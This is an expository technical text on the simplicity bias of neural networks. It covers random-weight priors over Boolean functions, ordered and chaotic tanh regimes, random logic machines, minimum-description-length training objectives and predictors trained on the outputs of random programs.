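When a network has only a few binary inputs, one can measure its prior over functions by drawing the weights at random many times and counting how often each function appears, without choosing a tolerance or a metric. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this for functions of seven bits in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They also varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions and measured how this affected learning.

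### Counting functions of seven bits

Mingard and colleagues' standard network is fully connected, with ten hidden layers of 40 neurons each and about 15,000 weights and offsets. Its activation function is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The network takes seven bits as input and outputs 1 if its final sum is above zero and 0 otherwise, so it computes one of $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions. They drew the weights from a bell curve centred on zero, recorded the network's answers to all 128 possible inputs, and repeated this 100 million times.

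In place of the Kolmogorov complexity $K$, they measure how well each table compresses. The inputs are in counting order, so the answers form a string $x$ of 128 bits. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm reads this string from left to right and cuts it into words, each of them the shortest passage that has not occurred before. Let $N(x)$ be the number of words and $\bar x$ the string read backwards. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the same study, define the complexity as

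$$\tilde K(x)=\log_2(128)\,\frac{N(x)+N(\bar x)}{2}$$

except that the two constant tables get a value of 7. The function that returns the last bit has the table 0101…01, which splits into 0, 1 and a long final word that continues the pattern. It also has three words when read backwards, so its complexity is 21.

The highest value in the experiments was 179, although a whole table takes only 128 bits to write out. The measure therefore exaggerates the complexity of irregular tables. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it harmless, because their conclusions depend mostly on the lower part of the scale.

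The frequencies stay below a limit that falls exponentially with complexity:

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on the function. For the standard network, Mingard puts $a$ at 1, so each extra word in the table divides the limit by 128.

The frequencies also follow Zipf's law, under which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. The most common function has a probability of about $1/(128\ln 2)$, or 1.1 per cent, and the hundredth has about 0.011 per cent. By this law, only the 1.1 million most common functions would each appear at least once, on average, in 100 million draws, and together they have 16 per cent of the probability. The experiment therefore measures individual probabilities for only a tiny fraction of the functions.

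Some simple functions are far less probable than the exponential upper limit allows. Mingard and colleagues looked for the five-bit function whose output table repeats 1001 eight times. The function is 1 exactly when the last two bits are equal, and it never appeared in 100 million draws. They attribute this to the function needing unusually simple weights, which few random settings provide. The function could still be more probable than average, since an average function of five bits would appear only about once in four billion draws.

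### Ordered and chaotic networks

Random networks can be biased towards simple functions and still usually compute complex ones, because complex functions are far more numerous. About $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If the probability is instead proportional to $2^{-aK}$ with $a = 0.8$, the total probability of all functions of complexity $K$ grows as $2^{0.2K}$. Functions of complexity 120 then have about a million times as much total probability as those of complexity 20, although each simple function is still far more probable than each complex one.

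Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by increasing $\sigma_w$, the standard deviation of the random weights. A tanh neuron with a weight of 0.5 turns inputs of 0.1 and −0.1 into 0.05 and −0.05, while one with a weight of 8 turns them into 0.66 and −0.66. Small weights thus bring signals closer together and large weights can drive them apart, and the effect compounds over many layers.

In the ordered regime, deep layers respond to all inputs in nearly the same way, so changing one input bit rarely changes the answer. This favours regular tables. In the chaotic regime, even similar inputs produce very different signals. As the width, the depth and $\sigma_w$ all go to infinity, the signals for different inputs become independent. Each of the $m$ inputs then gets a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, so every function has probability $2^{-m}$ and no bias remains.

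The experiment covered values of $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 8. At $\sigma_w=1$, the probability is spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity, as expected from the cancellation. At $\sigma_w=8$, complex functions have nearly all of the probability. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions still have about $10^{25}$ times the average probability, but the average is so low that such a function would appear only about three times in 100 trillion draws.

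This estimate is an extrapolation. In networks with ten layers and $\sigma_w$ of 4 or 8, no function appeared more than once, so the counts don't show which functions are more probable. Mingard and colleagues therefore also sampled functions of four and five bits. There are only 65,536 functions of four bits, and with five bits the constant functions are common enough to appear even in chaotic networks. The smaller systems showed the same difference between the two regimes.

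Networks with ReLU neurons have almost the same prior as tanh networks with $\sigma_w=1$, and their prior barely changes with $\sigma_w$, so the experiment needed tanh. In a ReLU network without offsets, multiplying every weight by the same positive number also multiplies the final sum by a positive number, which doesn't change the network's answer.

### Test error and agreement with trained networks

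To see how the bias affects learning, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they classified all 64 correctly, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random initializations for each target function. $2^{64}$ functions fit the training examples, and one chosen at random would get half of the test inputs wrong on average.

On simple targets, the networks with $\sigma_w=8$ made significantly more test errors than those with $\sigma_w=1$, but both did badly on very complex targets. The function that the $\sigma_w=1$ networks found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the $\sigma_w=8$ networks found functions more complex than the target. In a variant with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the $\sigma_w=1$ networks found no solutions with complexity above about 70, and the $\sigma_w=8$ networks found none below that.

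Changing $\sigma_w$ also changes where gradient descent starts, so the difference in error could come from the training instead of the prior. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned functions without using any trained networks. They multiplied the prior by $(1-\epsilon)^m$, the probability that a function with error rate $\epsilon$ fits $m$ examples:

$$P(K\mid S)\;\propto\;P(K)\,\big\langle(1-\epsilon)^m\big\rangle$$

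where $S$ is the training set, $P(K)$ is the total probability of complexity $K$ in random networks, and the angle brackets denote an average over the five functions of that complexity with the fewest errors.

The predictions reproduced the main features of the trained networks' results in both regimes, for several targets and training set sizes. Averaging over one, five or fifty functions made little difference. In a separate test with squared error, Mingard and colleagues approximated exact Bayesian learning by training only the last layer of a network 16,384 neurons wide. The functions it learned had a similar distribution of complexities.

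The agreement is good evidence that most of the difference between the two regimes comes from the prior. It is weaker evidence about which function a network will learn, because the comparison groups all functions of the same complexity. Two learners could match on this measure and still tend to learn different functions within each group.

The prior also limits the error through a bound from statistical learning theory. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that a random network fits all $m$ training examples. For at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all training sets, a Bayesian learner's average error is at most

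$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}\right)$$

With 64 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 31 per cent if a random network fits the examples with probability $2^{-20}$. If all functions are equally probable, $P(S)$ is $2^{-64}$ and the bound is 57 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

No learner does better than guessing on average over all $2^{128}$ possible targets, so one that beats guessing on simple functions must do worse than guessing on others. For example, networks with $\sigma_w=1$ trained on 16 of the 32 inputs of five-bit parity did worse than chance on the rest. On seven-bit parity, however, they generalised well when trained on 100 of the 128 inputs. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the large share of inputs used for training may be part of the reason.

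Mingard and colleagues also tested image classifiers with 200 neurons per layer, using 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Larger $\sigma_w$ and more layers again led to more test errors. There are too many possible images to list a classifier's answer to each one, so for the digits they measured complexity by the proportion of images for which a small change in the pixels changes the answer. When they randomised a quarter or half of the digits' training labels, which makes the target more complex, the ordered networks lost much of their advantage. The pattern matches the results for seven bits, but these systems were too large for the researchers to repeat the Bayesian prediction.

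### Other architectures

Recent work from the same group extends the sampling to other architectures and datasets. Mingard reports that the prior follows Zipf's law in every successful model in the study, and proves that efficient learning requires such a prior. Too much probability goes to the enormous number of rare functions if it falls off more slowly with rank, and many targets become almost impossible to learn if it falls off faster.

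The thesis also argues that the universal prior approaches Zipf's law. This is weak evidence that networks resemble the universal prior, because Zipf's law specifies how probability falls with rank but not which functions have the high ranks. The law would hold equally well if the order of all $2^{128}$ functions were reversed, so that the most irregular tables came first.

Mingard drew random weights for two-layer networks that correspond to logical formulas, and used a different measure of simplicity, the number of literals in a function's shortest formula. The probability of a function fell exponentially with this number, which is a bias towards direct simplicity.

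In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence step by step. Sensitivity is how often changing one input bit changes the answer. Mingard and colleagues cite this work as further evidence of a simplicity bias and report that sensitivity correlates well with other measures of complexity. Given Musat's doubts about random weights in looped transformers, these results may not carry over to networks that can run programs of any length.

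### Random logic in layers

Fink's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* replaces neurons with random logic gates, a simpler system that allows an exact calculation. Each layer has $k$ gates, and each gate computes a randomly chosen Boolean function of all $k$ signals from the layer below. A single gate at the top gives the output. At depth 0 there is only this top gate, and each further layer adds one to the depth.

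With two inputs, a machine of depth 1 has three gates. Each gate can be any of 16 functions, so there are $16^3 = 4{,}096$ possible machines. Counting them all gives the second column of percentages below, and the same method works at greater depths.

| Function of two bits | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always 0 | 6.3% | 16.6% | 24.9% | 31.2% |
| AND | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
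| The first bit | 6.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Exclusive or | 6.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

The probability of a function depends only on the number of ones in its table. Let $\ell=2^k$ be the length of the table, and suppose that a machine's table has $i$ ones. A new layer at the bottom sends each of the $\ell$ inputs to one of the $\ell$ possible signal patterns, all equally likely. Each entry in the new table is therefore 1 with a probability of $i/\ell$, and the probability that the new table has $j$ ones is

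$$\binom{\ell}{j}\left(\frac{i}{\ell}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{i}{\ell}\right)^{\ell-j}$$

For example, if a table of four entries has a single 1, the next layer removes it with probability $(3/4)^4$, or about 32 per cent. Once a table is constant, further layers can't change it.

Fink checked the formula by listing every machine, or by sampling two million when there were too many to list. The results matched the formula exactly or within sampling error.

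As layers are added, the machines that do not compute a constant spread out almost evenly over the possible numbers of ones. In the limit, the least common number is at least 63 per cent as frequent as the most common. Only a few tables have very few or very many ones, so each of these gets a large share of the probability. Fink measures the complexity of a function with $w$ ones by the bits needed to state $w$ and then pick one of the tables with that many ones:

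$$I(f)=\log_2\binom{2^k}{w}+\log_2(2^k+1)$$

If the spread over $w$ were perfectly even, the probability of $f$ would be exactly $2^{-I(f)}$.

*Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) is mainly about the effect of depth. As depth increases, the spread evens out well before the constant functions take over, which leaves a range of depths at which most machines still compute something other than a constant, with a strong bias towards low $I$. With six inputs, the probability of "always 1" is 0.1 per cent at depth 9, 5.6 per cent at 27, 29.9 per cent at 81 and 48.4 per cent at 243, and "always 0" is equally common. The constants begin to dominate at a depth of roughly $2^k$.

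Greater depth therefore increases the bias in these machines, whereas in chaotic tanh networks it reduces the bias. This is because a layer of $k$ gates has only $2^k$ possible patterns of signals. Two inputs that produce the same pattern in one layer remain indistinguishable in all later layers, and a pair merges in this way with probability $1/2^k$ in each layer. In an infinitely wide chaotic network, two different inputs never merge. Fink conjectures that any repeated use of irreversible rules creates a bias towards simple outputs.

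But $I$ is a crude measure of simplicity. With seven inputs, "return the first bit", parity and a typical irregular table with 64 ones all have an $I$ of about 131 bits, which is the maximum for a seven-bit function and slightly more than it takes to write out the table. Fink relates the result to Solomonoff's argument that random programs tend to produce compressible outputs, but the machines are more likely to produce each unbalanced table than each balanced one, and equally likely to produce regular and irregular tables with the same balance.

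Real networks seem to have both kinds of bias. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that a single neuron with random weights and no offset is equally likely to produce each possible number of ones. They also report that in deeper networks, 0101… is much more common than the average table with equal numbers of zeros and ones.

Johnston and colleagues found a similar pattern in biology. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), they report that when developmental instructions are drawn at random, symmetric structures come up more often than their share of all possible structures would predict. This suggests that the bias does not require neurons, but it does not show that symmetric neural networks are more probable than others.

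### From compressible tables to the universal prior

A network can produce a repetitive table without reusing any of its parts. The fully connected networks in these experiments have no loops or shared weights, yet a single connection from the last input to the output is enough to produce 0101…01, which contains the same pair of bits 64 times. Conversely, a network that repeats one scrambling step, like the xorshift generator, can produce a table in which the Lempel–Ziv algorithm finds no pattern.

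Lempel–Ziv complexity also depends on the order of the inputs. Mingard and colleagues accept that a complicated order would give very different values, but argue that one would then have to count the bits needed to specify the order. This is a good answer for arbitrary orders, since specifying one of the $128!$ possible orders takes about 716 bits.

Specifying a renumbering of the seven input bits takes only about 12 bits, however, and the renumbering can also change the measured complexity. "Return the first bit" has a complexity of 21, while "return the fourth bit" has a complexity of 28 because its table alternates between blocks of eight zeros and eight ones and needs one more word. Yet a fully connected network with independent random weights computes both functions with the same probability, because swapping the weights of the two inputs turns one function into the other. A difference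 of one word can therefore come from the numbering alone, although it lowers the limit on $P(f)$ by a factor of 128 when $a=1$.

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison between $\sigma_w=1$ and $\sigma_w=8$ using the balance of zeros and ones and the length of the shortest logical formula instead of Lempel–Ziv complexity. All three measures gave the same broad contrast, so the bias is unlikely to be an artefact of the Lempel–Ziv compressor. Because the measures agree, however, the experiments can't show whether random networks are biased towards repetition, short part-by-part descriptions or merely unbalanced tables.

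An exponential relation between probability and complexity appears whenever the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity and the total probability is spread evenly over the levels of complexity, so it is not evidence specifically for the universal prior. Fink's machines show the same relation, and they do not run programs. For tables of 128 bits, the constant from the choice of reference machine can be larger than the whole range of complexities, and Sterkenburg's objection that any prior is a simplicity bias under some code applies fully.

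Mingard and colleagues note that neural networks cannot reproduce the universal prior, because it is uncomputable and networks are computable. They see a qualitative similarity, since a network's prior and the universal prior both keep every hypothesis and give simpler ones exponentially more weight. They leave open "whether these connections are superficial or profound".

However, uncomputability matters only when the range of inputs is unlimited. For seven-bit inputs, a finite list of probabilities could match the universal prior to any precision, so no experiment of this size could detect the difference. A sharper test would have to follow the same functions as the number of inputs grows and check whether those with short programs keep their share of the probability. Mingard and colleagues studied only discrete functions and classification, and left the prior over continuous functions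 to later work.

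## Experiments that search for networks with short descriptions

Sampling random networks measures the preference for simple functions that a network has before training. Researchers have also tried to add such a preference by including the network's description length in the score that the search minimises. If the resulting network generalises badly, either the simplicity measure or the search may be the cause. One can find out which by building a network that generalises well by hand and comparing the two scores. The search has failed if the trained network scores worse than the hand-built one, and the measure is wrong if the trained network scores better but generalises worse.

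### Charging for precision

In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed describing each weight only as precisely as the network needs. They added random noise to the weights, and the more noise a weight tolerates, the fewer bits it takes to describe. Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1. If the network works equally well with the weight anywhere in an interval of width 0.5, specifying that interval takes two bits, while an interval 1/512 wide would take ten.

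The "bits back" argument justifies this charge. Alice draws a weight at random from the distribution $\beta$ of values that work, and sends it to Bob in a code based on the prior $\alpha$. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, reconstruct $\beta$, and work out which random bits she used to draw the weight. Those bits can carry some other message, so Alice subtracts them from the cost. On average, the weight costs

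$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\left[\log_2\frac{\beta(w)}{\alpha(w)}\right]$$

bits. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, and Shaw and colleagues use it as the cost of a transformer's weights.

*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) used a related MDL argument to search for large connected regions of weight settings where the error stays roughly constant. The algorithm needs second derivatives of the error, but its computing time grows at the same rate as that of ordinary gradient training.

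Counting precision avoids a defect of the weight norm, which can differ between networks that compute the same function, such as the one-neuron networks with $w=1, v=1$ and $w=2, v=0.5$. Suppose the output for $x=1$ may be off by about 0.1. In the first network, each weight can then vary by about 0.1 on its own. In the second, $w$ can vary by 0.2 but $v$ only by 0.05. The product is 0.01 in both cases, so under a uniform prior the two settings take the same number of bits.

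If a code describes each weight separately, repeating a weight saves no bits, so a thousand equal weights take a thousand times as many bits as one.

Steven Nowlan and Hinton had introduced a partial remedy, soft weight sharing, in 1992. Their prior is a mixture of several bell curves, and training adjusts their centres and widths along with the weights. If many weights gather around a few values, the curves can become narrow, and describing each weight takes little more than the bits needed to identify its curve.

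The layer that copies 1,000 bits has 1,000 weights of one and 999,000 of zero. Under a mixture with narrow peaks at these values, in the right proportions, a zero takes about 0.0014 bits to encode and a one takes about ten. The whole layer takes about 11,400 bits, compared with 16 million for a plain list of 16-bit weights. A layer that outputs the same bits in a scrambled order also takes about 11,400 bits, because soft weight sharing saves bits when values repeat but not when they are arranged regularly.

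### Evolving recurrent networks under an MDL score

A recurrent network feeds some of its neurons' outputs back into the network when the next symbol arrives, and it applies the same weights to every symbol in a string. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) describes such networks neuron by neuron. Its encoding has no repeat instruction, but it needs to describe a loop only once.

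The code specifies the number of neurons, all the connections, and each neuron's type, activation function and offset. It encodes every weight as a fraction with a sign, a numerator and a denominator. A weight of 0.1 (1/10) therefore has a shorter code than a weight of 0.02234 (1117/50,000). A norm penalty would instead favor 0.02234 because it is smaller.

The networks had to predict the next symbol in strings from six small formal languages. One language consists of a's followed by an equal number of b's, which requires a counter. Another consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, which requires a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. A third is a toy version of English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

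For each language, Abudy and colleagues had a "golden" network whose predicted probabilities match the true ones. They placed one copy of it in the starting population of a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps those with lower scores. The algorithm evolved 500 groups of 500 networks for up to 25,000 generations. The score was the code length of 500 training strings plus a penalty: the network's description length, the sum of its absolute weights ($L_1$) or the sum of their squares ($L_2$). A fourth version had no penalty but limited the network's description to three times the length of the golden network's.

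The table gives the percentage by which each selected network's code for the test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum.

| Language | Description length | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | No penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
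| Nested additions | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The one negative value is possible because a finite test set only approximates the language.

Every search started with a perfect network in the population, so the poor results for the norm penalties are mainly due to the measure, not the search. With one kind of bracket, the network selected under $L_1$ encoded the training strings in 56 fewer bits than the golden network, but it took 753 bits to describe, compared with 113. Its MDL score is therefore worse than the golden network's, but it could still be selected under $L_1$ because the extra structure can have small weights.

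The description-length penalty did not always keep a perfect network either. For the language with two kinds of bracket, the golden network took 579 bits and the selected one took 327. The selected network needed about nine more bits for the training strings, so its total was 243 bits shorter, but its predictions on the test strings were 2 per cent worse than the optimum. In a second experiment, where the algorithm could change only weights and offsets, it found a 490-bit network for this language that matched the optimum. If the selected network kept needing nine extra bits per 500 strings, the 490-bit network would need roughly 19 times as much training data to reach a shorter total. With limited data, MDL can select a short approximation over the exact rule.

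In the second experiment, the penalties hardly differed on the two languages with equal numbers of letters, where every network was within 0.2 per cent of the optimum. This is little evidence about long strings, because the test weights each string by its probability. Strings with more than 20 a's have a combined probability of only 0.08 per cent, so a network could miscount beyond that point with almost no effect on its score, unless it gave the correct symbol a probability of nearly zero. The penalties differed more on the bracket languages. With one kind of bracket, the excess over the optimum was 0.1 per cent for description length and between 1.1 and 1.3 per cent for the other three versions. With two kinds, it was 0.0 per cent for description length, 2.8 per cent for $L_1$ and 11.2 per cent for $L_2$.

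Abudy and colleagues could not use gradient descent to minimize their MDL score, because the length of a fraction does not change smoothly with its value. They trained golden networks for three languages with $L_1$, $L_2$ or no penalty, and all of them drifted away from the perfect solution. However, they tried only one penalty strength, which may have been too strong, since both norm penalties also worsened the fit to the training strings on the language with one kind of bracket.

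These experiments provide less evidence about whether a search can find a good network from scratch. Lan and colleagues (2022) had earlier used an MDL score to learn several formal languages perfectly, but their method failed on the one with two kinds of bracket. Abudy and colleagues attribute that failure to the limits of the search.

### Genomes that generate connections

A network's description can be much shorter if it gives a rule for generating the connections instead of listing them. In HyperNEAT, a method for evolving networks, every neuron has coordinates. The genome is a small network that takes the coordinates of two neurons and returns the weight of the connection between them. If the weight depends only on the distance between the neurons, the same pattern of weights appears everywhere, as in a convolutional network. A function symmetric about the centre produces mirror-image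 wiring.

For the copying layer, the genome has to return 1 if the two coordinates are equal and 0 otherwise. This rule is the same whether the layer copies ten bits or a million. In an early test on a visual task, the evolved genome encoded a regularity that held across the whole visual field, and could then generate higher-resolution networks without losing performance.

*On The Performance Of Indirect Encoding Across The Continuum Of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) compared this indirect encoding with direct ones, which specify each part of a network individually, on problems of varying regularity. The indirect encoding's advantage grew as the problems became more regular and so had more structure to exploit.

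One reason is that a genome that encodes a regular pattern has to become longer for every connection that departs from it, much as a function that is symmetric except at a few inputs needs extra bits for each exception. Clune and colleagues suggest combining the indirect encoding with a separate refinement process. The genome could supply the overall pattern, and the refinement could adjust individual connections.

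The encoding affects the search as well as the description. One mutation of the genome can change thousands of connections in a coordinated way, whereas a direct encoding would need thousands of separate mutations. Comparing performance alone therefore can't show how much of the advantage comes from a preference for short descriptions and how much from regular networks being easier to find.

In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber represent a network's weights as a sum of waves, described by their coefficients. This description is short when the weights follow a smooth or periodic pattern. A hundred equal weights need a single coefficient, and weights that rise and fall slowly across the hundred need only one or two more. But if one weight differs sharply from the rest, nearly all the coefficients are needed to reproduce the weights exactly.

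Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) trained a generating network by gradient descent instead of evolving it. Their "genome" network receives binary labels for two neurons and outputs the weight between them. For two layers of 1,024 neurons each, with about 1.05 million connections between them, the two labels take 20 bits in total. A genome network with 50 hidden neurons would then have 1,101 weights and offsets, for a compression factor of about 950. They reported that they could compress several standard architectures by orders of magnitude, and that the generated networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further training.

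### Programs that write the weights

Jürgen Schmidhuber went further and let an arbitrary program write the weights. In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), he argued that earlier measures of simplicity were less powerful and less universal than those based on Kolmogorov complexity.

In his best-known test, a single linear neuron has 100 binary inputs and must output the number of ones. It is correct for every input only if all its weights equal 1. The three training examples give three equations for 100 unknown weights, so infinitely many settings fit.

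If each input is 1 half the time, about 12 or 13 of the 100 inputs are zero in all three examples, so gradient descent leaves their weights at their starting values. Setting these weights to 1 because the others are 1 would require a bias toward repeated values, which gradient descent lacks.

Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020) reproduced the experiment in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*. They used the same kind of machine, which has 13 instructions, including adding, copying, jumping and writing a weight. They ran a version of Levin search, which tries short programs first and gives them more running time than long ones. Another reproduction, cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs*, gives the search order as program length plus the logarithm of running time.

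The shortest programs that fitted the examples in Piepenbrock and Brugman's search had four numbers. There were two, and both also worked on all other inputs. One is `1, 0, 2, 0`. The instruction `1, 0` writes the number stored at address 0 as the next weight, and `2, 0` jumps back to address 0. The program is stored starting at address 0, so the number it reads there as data is its own first number, 1. It writes a 1, jumps back and repeats until it has filled all 100 weights, which takes 201 steps.

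That solution depends on the numbering of the instructions. If the write instruction had the number 5, the program `5, 0, 2, 0` would set every weight to 5. The other solution, `1, 1, 2, 0`, would still write ones if the instruction had a different number, because the number it writes is stored at address 1, which holds the write instruction's own argument.

In a second task, the output must be the sum of the positions whose inputs are 1. The correct weights are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. A short program can write them by increasing a counter, but their squares add up to 328,350, compared with 100 for the counting task. Measured by a norm penalty, the second solution would therefore be far more complex, although its program is only slightly longer.

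Here the measure and the search both succeeded, but on a network with one neuron and solutions of a few instructions. The search would soon become infeasible for longer programs. Even in the reproduction, Piepenbrock and Brugman limited the machine's working memory to ten cells, because the original's 1,000 cells would have made their search too large.

### A compact parity network that training misses

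Gradient training can handle far more weights than program search, provided that the description length changes smoothly with the weights. Shaw and colleagues built an objective for transformers that meets this condition. It combines the bits-back code length with a prior made of several Gaussians, much like soft weight sharing. They proved that codes of this type can describe a program stored in the weights using about as many bits as the program itself.

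The experiment used the parity task. The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 bits, and the test strings had 21 to 40 bits. The transformer had 42 layers, each with two attention heads, and 128-dimensional signals. Standard transformers usually fit the training lengths on this task but fail on longer strings.

Shaw and colleagues also used a compiler to turn a short algorithm into transformer weights. The algorithm moves along the string one position per layer and flips a running bit whenever it reaches a 1. They used the compiled network as a reference point for judging training from random weights.

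| Starting weights and training | Bits for the network | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random, ordinary objective | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random, description-length objective | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built, description-length objective | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classified every training string correctly. On longer strings, the two that started from random weights were only slightly better than guessing, which would get about 50 per cent right. The four-percentage-point difference between them is weak evidence that the new objective helps, especially since training ended far from the objective's minimum.

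Sending the 100,000 labels directly, at one bit each, would take 100,000 bits. The network trained with the description-length objective takes 28 times as many bits to describe. A network that ignored its input and gave each answer a probability of one half would score far better on this objective, because all its weights could stay at the prior.

The hand-built network totals 870 bits, about 1/3,200 of the trained network's total. The trained network therefore fails to generalise because the search missed a much better-scoring network. The comparison is weaker evidence for the measure. It shows that this good network scores far better than the trained ones under the objective, but 870 bits is only an upper bound on the minimum. Some network with an even shorter description might fit strings of up to 20 bits and fail on longer ones.

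The hand-built network stores the algorithm in its ordinary weights and leaves the extra positions, where the proof puts the program, effectively unused. It does not simulate a Turing machine, so the result does not test the theorem's construction either.

The starting point may partly explain why the description was so long. Shaw and colleagues found that the transformer learned to fit the data only if its weights began with very little noise. By the bits-back argument, weights with little noise take many bits to describe, so training had to begin with a long description and then shorten it.

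Shaw and colleagues mostly used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. With plain stochastic gradient descent, describing the network took 2.4 million bits, slightly fewer than before, but describing the training labels took 158,000 bits and accuracy on longer strings was 49.6 per cent. The optimiser clearly affects which kind of bad solution training reaches. They did not try every starting point or training schedule, so the failure may not extend to all gradient methods.

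### Why the shared prior collapsed

To find out what went wrong, Shaw and colleagues tried a much smaller problem, copying four bits. Their network had 16 hidden neurons. Its 148 weights and offsets all shared one prior, a mixture of three bell curves.

A simple solution uses only three values. It connects each input to its own hidden neuron, and that neuron to the matching output, both with a weight of 20. Every offset is −10, and all other weights are zero. If the input is 1, the hidden neuron outputs 10 and the final sum is 190, which the output function turns into a probability of practically 1. If the input is 0, the final sum is −10, which gives a probability of about 0.00005.

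Three narrow peaks at 20, 0 and −10 fit these weights well, and the hand-built network had a total code length of 99 bits. From random weights, the best of five runs reached 337. The runs differed in how heavily they weighted the network's description against the data:

| Weight on the network's description | Bits for the network | Bits for the data | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 2,640 | 54% |
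| 0.1 | 32 | 1,900 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 224 | 112 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 288 | 54 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 298 | 51 | 100% |

Training with a strong penalty kept the network's description short, but the network learned almost nothing. With a weaker penalty, it learned to copy, but its weights had no compact pattern. Changing the penalty's strength did not lead to the hand-built solution, which has a shorter code than the best trained network in both parts.

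The learned prior had collapsed into a single broad peak, which Shaw and colleagues consider a possible cause of the failure. A precise weight takes many bits to encode anywhere under a broad prior, but fewer at the centre of a narrow peak.

A plausible explanation for the collapse is that the random starting weights form one broad cloud, which a single bell curve describes well. Separate narrow peaks shorten the description only after the weights have gathered around a few values, and little pushes the weights to gather there until the peaks exist. Training would have to make both changes together, but each step follows only the immediate improvement.

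The same problem could occur in the parity network, although Shaw and colleagues examined the collapse only in the small network. They suggest using optimisation methods that discourage the collapse, or different codes. The genetic algorithm of Abudy and colleagues can jump from one fraction to another without passing through the values in between, which have longer codes, but it is much less efficient than gradient descent on large networks.

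### Training on the outputs of random programs

Another approach puts the universal prior into the training data and leaves the network's description out of the objective. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time.

If coin flips determine the programs, the outputs are samples from the universal prior $M$. With enough samples, the predictor with the lowest logarithmic loss gives each next symbol its probability under $M$, apart from a correction for programs that stop. The network has to learn one strategy that works across all these programs. On a new sequence, its weights stay fixed, and it adapts through its memory of the symbols so far.

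In practice, a data generator has to stop programs that run too long. Grau-Moya and colleagues allowed each program up to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. They prove that the samples approach $M$ as the limits on program length, running time and output length rise. The guarantee for the network also assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the required predictions, and training that finds the right weights.

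Most random programs produce dull output, so the paper also considers drawing some programs more often than coin flips would. It proves that the prior stays universal under three mild conditions: the sampling rule must be computable, every finite program prefix must have a positive probability, and a prefix's probability must approach zero as the prefix grows longer. The resulting prior is exactly the universal prior of some other reference machine. For the paper's programming language, a better sampling rule yielded 137 times as many interesting programs.

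The theorem also makes the choice of reference machine matter in practice, because different universal sampling rules can give a network very different training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that their machine may not give a high probability to the tasks people care about, whereas text written by people is already close to those tasks.

The experiments used five types of network, including transformers and LSTMs, in three sizes. Each training run used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. Larger networks generally predicted the program outputs better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict.

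Nobody can compute the ideal predictions, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on the ideal loss. They took the program that generated each sequence, removed its unnecessary instructions and calculated the bound from the prior probability of the shortened program. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, although they weren't given the programs. But this doesn't show how close a network is to the ideal, because the bound is loose. The universal prior adds up the probabilities of all the programs that produce a sequence, and some may be much shorter than the one the generator ran.

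A separate experiment used data from random sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of preceding bits. The context tree weighting algorithm makes the best possible predictions for this class by averaging over all the sources. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched it on sequences of the length used in training. Gradient training can therefore find weights that carry out a complicated Bayesian average, at least for a class much narrower than all programs.

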